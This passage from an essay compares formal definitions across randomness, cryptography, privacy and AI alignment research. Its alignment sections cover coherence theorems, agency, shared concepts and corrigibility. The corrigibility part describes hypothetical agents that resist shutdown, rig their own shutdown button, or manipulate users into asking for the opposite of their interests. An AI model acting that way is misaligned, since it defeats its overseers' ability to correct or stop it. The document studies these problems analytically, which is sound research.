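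These proofs are substantive because they connect definitions that express different concerns, those of a statistician, a programmer and a gambler. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi say in their textbook that the agreement "constitutes evidence" that Martin-Löf randomness matches our intuitive notion. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) calls the concept robust for the same reason. According to *Randomness* (2015), people who work on the foundations of the subject consider the problem of formalizing randomness solved.

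### Rivals with equivalents of their own

Claus-Peter Schnorr, who helped to prove these equivalences, thought Martin-Löf's definition was too strong. An algorithm can list the strings in a Martin-Löf test, but there may be no way to calculate their total probability. Schnorr wanted tests and bets that people could calculate, so he proposed two weaker definitions. A sequence is computably random if no betting strategy with computable stakes wins an unlimited amount on it. It is Schnorr random if it passes every test whose probabilities are computable.

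There are also stronger definitions, such as 2-randomness, whose tests may consult a list of which computer programs eventually stop, although no algorithm can produce such a list. The number Ω is the probability that a program stops if we choose its bits by tossing a coin. The binary digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random but not 2-random, because a gambler who knew which programs stop could calculate every digit and win every bet.

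Christopher Porter noticed that these rivals have equivalent definitions of their own. For example, 2-randomness can also be defined with tests, bets or compression. He concludes that agreement is evidence of correctness "only in the presence of a unique locus of equivalent definitions", meaning a single cluster of them. Computability has one cluster, since there is no other serious candidate for what a clerk can calculate. Randomness has several, so we can't use the agreement within each cluster to decide which one correctly defines randomness.

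Even if Martin-Löf's definition is right and the others are mistaken, the mistaken definitions also have sets of equivalents, so having equivalents is not evidence that a definition is right.

Porter calls the pattern schematic equivalence. The three definitions share a template with one blank, which is how much power we allow the tests, gamblers and compressing machines. If we fill in the blank differently, the definitions still agree with each other, but on a different notion of randomness. In his view, this explains what the notions have in common without making any one of them the true one.

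Adding a computability requirement to each definition does not guarantee that they will be equivalent. If we require computable stakes in the betting definition and computable probabilities in the testing definition, we get Schnorr's two notions, which are not equivalent. Some sequences pass every test with computable probabilities, but a gambler with computable stakes can still win by betting on them.

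In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter had already argued that we should judge definitions of randomness by how well they describe what is typical, not by whether they capture an intuitive conception. Many theorems establish that a property holds at almost every point. For instance, every increasing function has a well-defined slope almost everywhere. The points where every computable increasing function has a slope are exactly the computably random ones, and other theorems of this kind correspond to other notions of randomness, so each notion can be right for some purpose.

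### How much agreement should change our minds

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why these details matter. Suppose someone proposes a definition, and someone else proposes another. If the first definition is right, say that the second agrees with it with probability 0.8, because the second attempt might fail. If the first is wrong, say that the second agrees with probability 0.1, because it would have to go wrong in the same way. (Whether two definitions are equivalent is a mathematical fact, so these are the probabilities that a sensible person might assign before seeing a proof.)

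By Bayes' rule, a proof of equivalence multiplies the odds that the first definition is right by

0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

Someone who thought it 50% likely to be right should now think it about 89% likely.

If the same people came up with both definitions, or somebody adjusted the second until it fitted, wrong definitions would often agree too. If the 0.1 becomes 0.6, the factor is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and 50% rises only to 57%. Porter's objection also lowers the factor. If wrong definitions have equivalents as often as right ones do, the factor is 1, and we learn nothing from the agreement about which definition is right.

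More definitions help if they are independent, but Kreisel's systematic error sets a limit. Suppose that, if the first definition is wrong, there is a 5% chance that the whole field has made the same mistake. If it has, further definitions would agree as readily as if the first were right. The factor therefore can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however many definitions agree. This fits Hudson's doubts about going from 10 derivations to 13, since the remaining worry by then is an error that all of them share, and three more of the same kind do little to remove it.

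The cases so far suggest four tests for an argument from agreement:

1. Independent motives: each definition began from its own idea, and nobody adjusted one to fit another.
2. More than rewording: the proof has to construct something, such as a betting strategy out of a statistical test.
3. A single cluster: no serious rival has equivalent definitions of its own.
4. Grounding: a direct analysis of the informal notion supports one of the definitions.

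If an agreement fails on motives, rewording or rivals, wrong definitions would probably have agreed too. Grounding is separate evidence and the main protection against a mistake everyone shares. Computability does well on all four. Martin-Löf randomness does well on motives and proof, but it has rivals, and nobody seems to have grounded it as Turing grounded computability.

### Encryption

Goldwasser and Micali proposed both semantic security and ciphertext indistinguishability in one paper, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than if the definitions had come from separate motives. The proof of equivalence is short, but it does construct one kind of adversary from another. In the model, the factor for this pair is probably closer to 1.3 than to 8. Yao's definition started from a different problem, in which two people try to save bits. But it agreed with the others only after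 Sloan repaired it, and although he had other reasons for the repairs, they also made the proof work. The factor for Yao's definition is therefore somewhere between those two values, which makes his definition the most valuable of the three as evidence.

Encryption also has many clusters of equivalent definitions, because the two notions of secrecy agree under every attack model that allows some pattern of decryption queries. This is another schematic equivalence, where the blank is the attack model. The agreement is no evidence about which attack model is right (its factor is exactly 1), because the proof works equally well for silly and sensible models.

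Indistinguishability and non-malleability are equivalent under adaptive attacks but not under weaker ones, and Bellare and colleagues took this as support for the adaptive model. But a stronger attack model can make definitions agree without being more realistic. If the adversary could have the target ciphertext itself decrypted, no scheme would satisfy either definition, so the two would be trivially equivalent.

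Porter's objection still has less force here than in the case of randomness. The notions of randomness are rival definitions of one word, and often nothing in the situation decides between them. The attack models describe different situations, so designers can choose one based on how the system will be used. If a server responds to strangers' ciphertexts, its designers need a definition that allows decryption queries, whatever their intuitions about the true meaning of "secure". The remaining question is whether the definition correctly expresses that the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message, and the agreement between definitions is some evidence that it does.

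Grounding supports the same part of the definition. Once Katz and Lindell's students have required that an eavesdropper learn no function of the message, it is hard to think of anything more to require. The simulator argument is more direct, and about as convincing as Turing's argument about the clerk. If someone who never saw the ciphertext could do just as well as the eavesdropper, then intercepting it was useless.

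But it covers only the goal. Turing could list a clerk's powers because people had watched clerks for centuries and clerks' powers don't change. There is no comparable list for attackers, who have turned out to be able to measure a smart card's power consumption and read a server's error messages. The attack model therefore remains ungrounded, and an equivalence proof can't ground it.

### Differential privacy

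The equivalence between differential privacy and a limit on hypothesis tests is not evidence that differential privacy is the correct definition, because the proof only restates the definition. The total variation definition can let an agency publish a random person's full record, yet it has an equally exact translation into hypothesis tests, so having such a translation is no evidence that a definition of privacy is good.

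Other equivalences are harder to prove, but the definitions were not motivated independently of differential privacy. Kasiviswanathan and Smith developed an idea that came from two of the inventors of differential privacy, and Cuff and Yu chose their condition to be equivalent to it. Su's argument from Blackwell's theorem is compatible with many inequivalent definitions.

The neighbour relation must also be chosen separately. The equivalence holds whether neighbouring datasets differ in one purchase, one person or one household, so the agreement supports at most the general form of the definition, not a particular choice of neighbour relation. As with attack models, different choices fit different situations, so having several doesn't necessarily mean that the idea of privacy is confused.

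Differential privacy's strongest point is its grounding. If the aim is that nobody should learn anything about a person that depends on that person's data, the obvious way to make this exact is to compare a procedure's outputs with and without that person's record, as the definition does. Tschantz, Sen and Datta's causal account leads to the same comparison. Someone who finds this convincing has a good reason to accept the definition before hearing of any equivalent.

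The analysis doesn't determine how large ε should be, though, or justify using ratios of probabilities to measure a small difference. Anyone who wants protection from all inferences will also reject its starting point. So the case for differential privacy rests almost entirely on grounding, whereas in encryption the agreement between definitions provides additional evidence.

### Results that don't depend on the wording

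Agreement is useful even when it is poor evidence of correctness. Chen calls one of its uses coding invariance, meaning that a result that holds under many equivalent definitions does not depend on how any one of them is written. Mathematicians rely on this whenever they work together without checking whether they learned the same definition of a real number.

Chen gives an example of what can happen otherwise. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined a quantum version of the Turing machine without restricting the amplitudes, the numbers that govern its steps. Leonard Adleman and colleagues then proved that such machines could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. The power came from the infinitely many digits of an amplitude, which could encode which programs stop, and not from quantum physics. In the journal version of their paper, Bernstein and Vazirani allowed only amplitudes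 that a computer can calculate efficiently.

In ordinary public-key encryption, proving indistinguishability also proves semantic security, so it doesn't matter which one a theorem mentions. Under selective opening attacks, proving indistinguishability no longer proves semantic security, so a paper that calls a scheme secure has to specify which definition it uses.

Agreement between definitions of differential privacy protects better against accidents of wording when translating between them preserves the parameters. Translating the definition into statistical tests leaves ε and δ unchanged, so an auditor who measures error rates can contradict a designer who claims a bound on probability ratios. Translating it into an observer's beliefs and back can roughly double a small ε, even with the better bounds. A claim that a system is roughly private can still hold after this change, but a claim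 that it is slightly more private than a competitor may not.

Equivalent definitions also make mistakes easier to find, because they share the same faults. The total variation definition looks strict as a limit on tests, but its weakness becomes obvious only when we ask what an agency could publish without breaking the rule.

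## Definitions of rational choice, agency and concepts in alignment research

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on informal words as much as cryptography does. Researchers argue about whether an advanced AI would be rational, whether it would have goals and whether it would think in concepts that humans share. Each of these ideas has several formal definitions. Theorems connect some definitions of rational choice to each other, and likewise some definitions of shared concepts, but apparently no theorem connects the definitions of a goal-directed agent.

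### Expected utility

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, its utility, and always picks an option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this describes an agent's choices among gambles if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
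2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The proof constructs the utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the best prize is a house, with utility 1, and the worst is nothing, with utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a car and a 70% chance of the house, the car has utility 0.7. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing the car with that chance in any gamble, so a coin toss for the car is worth as much to it as a 35% chance of the house. The coin toss therefore has utility 0.35, which equals its expected utility,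 0.5 × 0.7.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles come with stated probabilities. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. For instance, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads must think rain is more than 50% likely.

### Sure losses

Other arguments start from what an agent can lose. Suppose a man thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and a dry day is also 60% likely. He should be willing to pay $6 each for two tickets, one that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. If he buys both, he spends $12 and gets back $10, so he loses $2 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Someone can make a Dutch book against an agent exactly when the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability.

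A policy for choosing actions is dominated if another policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is, roughly, that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability.

A market stall can sell ice cream, which earns $100 on a sunny day and nothing on a cold one, soup, which does the reverse, or sandwiches, which earn $40 in any weather. Selling sandwiches is dominated, because tossing a coin between ice cream and soup earns $50 on average in either weather. Sandwiches are also never the best choice, whatever the forecast. If the chance of sun is p, ice cream earns $100p on average and soup earns $100(1 − p), and at least one of these is always $50 or more. If sandwiches earned $60, no mixture of ice cream and soup would do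 as well in both kinds of weather, and sandwiches would be the best choice whenever the chance of sun was between 40% and 60%.

### The assumption of complete preferences

Three lines of work seem to converge on expected utility, and the proofs are nontrivial. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed a measure of payoffs for their theory of games, Savage wanted a foundation for statistics, and Wald wanted to rule out bad statistical procedures. But Savage built on von Neumann and Morgenstern, and all three results assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes. The first two theorems require this explicitly, while Wald's implies it by starting with a number for each outcome. The Dutch book argument does not need this assumption, but it covers only beliefs, so an agent can have consistent probabilities and still have no settled preference between two outcomes.

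For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited a group of results as "coherence theorems", including the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, and the complete class theorem. They took these theorems to prove that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to choose dominated strategies. Since an advanced AI would presumably avoid such strategies, they concluded that it would maximize expected utility, and many argued that it would probably seek power and resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked what each cited theorem states and found that none of them proves that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. The two representation theorems do not mention dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

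Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even if it always chooses one of two options when it must, because a choice need not reveal a preference or indifference. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

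A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, and an agent with preferential gaps can be vulnerable to one. For example, the agent might start with an egg and a dollar, and have no preference between an album and the egg, with or without the dollar. It may then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar.

But the agent can keep its gap and avoid the loss. Under Thornley's rule, it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar therefore refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, the rule never forces it to act against its preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all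 four conditions in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps.

### A contract about pizza

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown. In *Why not subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such gaps would not last. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They may get stuck with mushroom because John vetoes a change to anchovy, or with anchovy because David vetoes a change to pepperoni.

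Suppose that the two friends end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities to move 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, the figures become 30%, 30% and 40%. Both friends are better off, and the contract has filled the gap in their joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have a reason to complete their preferences, after which they maximize a utility function.

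They present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous, and admit that their friends, John and David, are inconsistently short-sighted. The two judge each trade only by its immediate result, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. A pair that followed Thornley's rule could move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without a contract, and the rule would stop them from making the same trades in reverse. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, went further with theorems showing that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. The theorems assume nothing about the length or complexity of the series of choices.

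Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. They give good reasons for an agent with complete preferences to maximize expected utility, but they don't show that an agent's preferences must be complete. Someone could reply that an agent with complete preferences would be just as capable and simpler to build. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what training or engineers will produce.

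Incomplete preferences also have their own representation theorem. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau removed completeness from a standard list of axioms and found that the agent's preferences are then represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks it higher, just as John and David jointly prefer pepperoni to mushroom because each of them does. Expected utility therefore has the same problem that Porter found with randomness, which is that rival definitions also have equivalents.

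People also disagree about how an agent with incomplete preferences should choose. Suppose an agent has no preference between an egg and an album, even when a dollar is added to one of them. A coin toss decides which goes in the left box and which in the right, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The principle of stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the left box, because it offers the same chances as the right but of slightly better prizes. Another principle, statewise maximality, allows either choice, because however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for stochastic dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

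Expected utility has some of the grounding that Turing gave to computability, since critics can examine its axioms one at a time. But one of them, completeness, has long been in doubt. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

### Three definitions of an agent

The definitions of a goal-directed agent draw heavily on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we treat something as an agent when attributing beliefs and goals to it helps us predict what it will do. For example, we predict a chess player's moves this way, but not the path of a planet.

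In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg calculate how likely a system is to be an agent rather than a device. They describe a device by a rule that assigns outputs to inputs, and an agent by a goal that it acts to achieve. They assign probabilities to many possible devices and agents, then use Bayes' rule to update them based on what the system does. They tried this on objects moving around a small simulated grid.

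In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use a causal test under which an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A person who discovers that a door opens outwards passes this test by pushing instead of pulling, while a falling rock fails it because it doesn't adjust its behaviour.

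Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. For a proposed goal and each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, and use it to predict the system's actions. With n possible actions, maximum-entropy goal-directedness is the best achievable average of

log₂(n × probability that the prediction gave to the action taken).

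(They use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.) If knowing the goal doesn't help us predict the system at all, the score is 0.

### A robot that finds food

Consider a robot that sees one of ten scenes, five with food on the left and five with food on the right, and then turns left or right. Its wiring is fixed, and it always turns towards the food.

Under the 2024 definition, the goal of reaching the food predicts every turn with certainty. The score is log₂(2 × 1), or 1 bit, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

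A simplified version of Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives nearly the same result. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules that assign a turn to each scene, so if all are equally likely, a device behaves like this robot with probability 1/1,024. An agent with one of four equally likely goals (reach the food, avoid it, go left or go right) behaves like the robot with probability 1/4. Even starting odds therefore become 256 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of about 99.6%. With only two scenes, there would be four possible rules, and the odds would remain even. A very simple system can thus have the highest possible score under one definition and only a 50% probability of being an agent under the other.

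In the causal test, we swap the wires to the motors, so that the command "left" turns the robot right. The robot still issues the same commands, so it misses the food every time. Because it doesn't adapt, it is not an agent by this test. A robot that learned from its mistakes would start giving the opposite commands and pass.

The verdict also depends on what we count as the system. If a factory tests every robot and rewires any that miss the food, the factory and the robot together do adapt.

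The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a poor learner finds the food 55% of the time and slowly returns to 55% after someone swaps its wires. It passes the causal test because it adapts, but its score is only about 0.007 bits.

These definitions aren't equivalent as they stand, and nobody seems to have published a theorem relating them or an experiment comparing all three. One could probably bring the last two closer by calculating the score over normal and swapped wiring together. The fixed robot would then find the food half the time and score 0, while a perfect learner would still score close to 1. But this would resemble Sloan's repairs to Yao's definition, because it changes one definition to make it agree with another. The agreement also wouldn't be independent, because MacDermott and Everitt helped write both papers, and all three papers start from Dennett.

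### Concepts that survive translation

An AI could be hard to align if it thought in concepts that people lack, because we couldn't tell it what we want or understand its plans. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that another has a given concept in some form. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations.

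Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, has a small example that suits their theory, although he uses it for a different one. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then drawn separately from that topic. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic has two properties:

1. Mediation: for someone who knows the topic, one word gives no further information about the others.
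2. Redundancy: any one of the words is enough to work out the topic.

A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and who each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

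If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each reveal its value. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose that Alice's latent follows from any latent Bob may use. He may use X₁ itself, since once he knows X₁, he learns nothing more about it from X₂. He may also use X₂. Alice must therefore be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

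The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The same side nearly always wins both batches, and someone who sees only one batch is on average 0.058 bits short of knowing which side won the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is at most about 0.12 bits short of knowing Carol's result.

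Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact can be worked out from either observation and the two observations are independent once we know that fact. The temperature of a gas comes close, because we can estimate it from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are almost independent once we know it. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

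### Filing information where it is needed

Sam Eisenstat proposed another account in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025). Demski (2025), in a review also called *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The system is scored only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better. Ordinary compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, but a clerk may then have to unpack everything to answer one question. Condensation instead organizes the collection so that small parts of it are enough to answer typical questions, a property that Demski (2026) calls local relevance in *Condensation and relevance*.

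In Kirchner's example, the notebooks contain facts about the three words, and each question asks for one of the words. The table compares three ways of filing the topic.

| Filing method | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for words 2 and 3 | Bits read for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each whole word separately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |
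| Lowest possible | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A perfect condensation requires the least possible reading for every set of questions, so the topic must be filed under exactly the words it concerns. If it is filed too narrowly, word 1 must include a second copy, and anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 reads the topic twice.

Eisenstat proved that two people's perfect condensations of the same data agree in the following sense. For any set of questions, each person can use everything they filed under that set and the larger sets containing it to work out everything the other person filed there. His objectivity theorem generalizes this result to imperfect condensations.

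### How the two theories compare

Both theories pick out the topic in Kirchner's example. They also pick out the bias of a coin or die tossed many times, as long as each observation, or group of observations, contains enough tosses to estimate the bias.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) proves that any natural latent gives a condensation if we file it under all the observations, though the allowed error doubles. It also proves that a good condensation contains a weak natural latent for any group of observations, meaning one that can be worked out from the group even if any one observation is missing. This is an ordinary natural latent if the observations share almost no information in smaller groups. Wentworth and Lorell's result that any two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

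The theories of condensation and natural latents are not equivalent, because condensation covers more cases. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Ann sees the first, Cara sees the second, and Ben sees both. Their three reports have no natural latent. A latent would have to include both coins to make the reports independent, but Ann's report doesn't reveal the second coin. A perfect condensation does exist. It assigns the first coin to Ann and Ben and the second to Ben and Cara. The two coins together are also a weak natural latent, since any two of the reports reveal both.

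In some cases neither theory yields a concept. Suppose two fair coins are flipped. Ann sees the first, Ben sees the second, and Cara learns only whether they match. Any two of their reports are independent but determine the third, so the three together contain only two bits. Storing each report separately takes three bits to retrieve all three, and every other storage scheme uses more bits than necessary for some set of questions. Demski notes that perfect condensation sometimes cannot even be approximated.

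### How independent the two theories are

Wentworth's search for concepts that many minds would share was public by May 2022, when he discussed it on the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Eisenstat's paper, three years later, acknowledges a similar motivation, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists both under one research agenda. But the definitions look different. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee of translation, while Eisenstat's scores measure how much effort it takes to look things up. Gillen and Chiang wrote that nobody before them had worked out the mathematical relation between the definitions, so Eisenstat probably didn't shape his to fit natural latents. The agreement between the definitions is some evidence that both theories capture something real about shared structure in data, but two definitions with the same aim could easily have the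 same gaps.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different minds have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this difference, since it also has conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct.

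Eisenstat's theorem shows that two people who both condense well will find matching concepts. This would be a useful fact about condensation, but it is agreement between minds rather than between definitions, so it doesn't show that condensation is the right definition of a concept. Any definition that picks out exactly one answer makes everyone who follows it agree. Eisenstat also deliberately aims for uniqueness. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), he looks for conditions "narrow enough to imply objectivity-like conclusions" but general enough to cover interesting data, and he concedes that his current definition of an almost perfect condensation involves many somewhat arbitrary choices.

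Sometimes two good models match only loosely. In one of Eisenstat's examples, a point moves one step up or down at random each second. One model might summarize a 1,000-second walk by the point's position after 500 seconds and then fill in each half, while another might start with its position after 450 seconds. Neither position determines the other, but a few positions from one model are enough to estimate any position in the other well, if the estimate can use slightly finer detail. Eisenstat asks whether we can expect a closer match.

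Neither theory includes a direct analysis of what people mean by a concept, comparable to Turing's analysis of a clerk. Demski's desk comes closest, but he finds the system of tags artificial. The theory also doesn't account for how much computation an answer requires, so a clerk may need a thousand years to work one out from a short notebook.

Kirchner has begun to test condensation on language models. He extracted features from their internal activity, worked out which words each feature concerned, and calculated the retrieval cost. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no facts, features from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each input with only a few active features, closed 86% of the gap between the cost of storing each word separately and the ideal cost. In another task, the planted fact was which of 50 words had come first. Principal component analysis, an older statistical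 method, did better on this task because the autoencoder split the fact into many narrow features such as "the first word is gym". These results show that the cost can distinguish between methods. Kirchner has not tested the agreement theorem itself, but he suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points to see whether they find the same concepts.

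## Definitions of corrigibility, deception, impact and fairness

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Among the properties people want AI systems to have besides shared concepts, it has the most formal definitions. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the problem that an agent that maximizes expected utility usually achieves more if it keeps running with its present goals. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it, even if it knows that they gave it the wrong goals. A corrigible system would tolerate or assist these corrections. It also wouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, would tend to repair broken safety measures, and would preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds other systems.

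### A button and a coin

To get something they could analyse, Soares and colleagues narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They listed five requirements for its utility function:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
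5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down when its button is pressed can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. The agent will try to keep people away from the button if the reward is too small, and will try to get it pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, which gives the agent exactly the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so that it acts as if nobody ever will.

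Because the agent considers only the cases in which the button stays unpressed, it can have a reason to get the button pressed in the cases it likes least. Suppose that it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. It also won't accept any inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down, which violates the fourth.

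Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution, and they weren't sure their list of requirements was right. The fourth and fifth requirements are in tension because they don't specify how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying easy to shut down.

### A chat bot that does the opposite of what people ask

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a variant of corrigibility in terms of behaviour, without mentioning the agent's reasons. An agent has shutdown instructability if it meets three conditions:

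1. Obedience: if the person asks it to shut down, it is certain to do so.
2. Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person asks whenever, given what they can observe, they would be better off on average with the agent shut down.
3. Caution: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of utility, set at 0.

The third condition excludes agents that make themselves indispensable. For example, if an agent has taken over a hospital's power supply, a sensible person will never ask it to shut down.

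They compare this with shutdown alignment, which requires only that the agent shuts down when the person would be better off, whether or not anybody asks. Instructability implies shutdown alignment, because a vigilant person asks in all those cases and an obedient agent complies. Their running example of a chat bot shows that the converse fails. Suppose half of its users gain 1 unit from talking to it, half lose 1, and shutting it down gives 0. An honest bot does as its users ask, so it stops for those it would harm, and the average gain is 1/2. Another bot confuses its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also stops for exactly the users it would harm, so the average gain is again 1/2.

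The second bot is shutdown aligned, but its users are clearly not in control. If they came to care only about being obeyed, and lost 1 unit of utility whenever the bot disregarded them, it would leave them at −1, worse off than with no bot.

Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want corrigibility because it makes a system non-obstructive, meaning that people would do at least as well with it as with it shut down, even if they had wanted something different. Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt proved a version of his conjecture, showing that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that doesn't make the person less vigilant.

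One direction is straightforward. If the person always asks when shutdown is better and the agent always complies, the person does at least as well on average as with the agent shut down. For the other direction, suppose the agent would ignore a request in some situation. Carey and Everitt construct a person who makes a request in that situation and for whom being ignored is extremely harmful. This person would be better off with the agent shut down, so the agent is obstructive. They treat a lapse in vigilance the same way.

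Among definitions of corrigibility, this result is the closest to the equivalences in cryptography. The informal idea of non-obstruction came from someone else, and the proof constructs a person whom the agent would fail. But Carey and Everitt wrote both formal definitions, and they had to use vigilance, which belongs to the other side of the equivalence, to limit the permitted changes. Without that limit the theorem would be false, because a person who stopped paying attention could be worse off even with an obedient agent. The equivalence also leaves out caution, so the agent with the hospital's power supply can be non-obstructive.

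### One choice under two definitions

*The Shutdown Problem* lists fewer requirements than Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, wants to meet these requirements with preferential gaps, the missing preferences that he defended in the dispute over expected utility. His agents have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. He argues that a competent agent of this kind would satisfy a condition called Neutrality. Suppose that options A and B make the same lengths of life possible, and that A is at least as good as B given each length and better given some length. A neutral agent picks A, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

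In his example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of running for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting costs it a paperclip however long it runs.

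Carey and Everitt's definition also rules out resisting, because an agent that keeps running 90% of the time after a shutdown request is not obedient. It permits the other option only if the remaining 10% is the chance that nobody requests shutdown, rather than the chance that the button fails.

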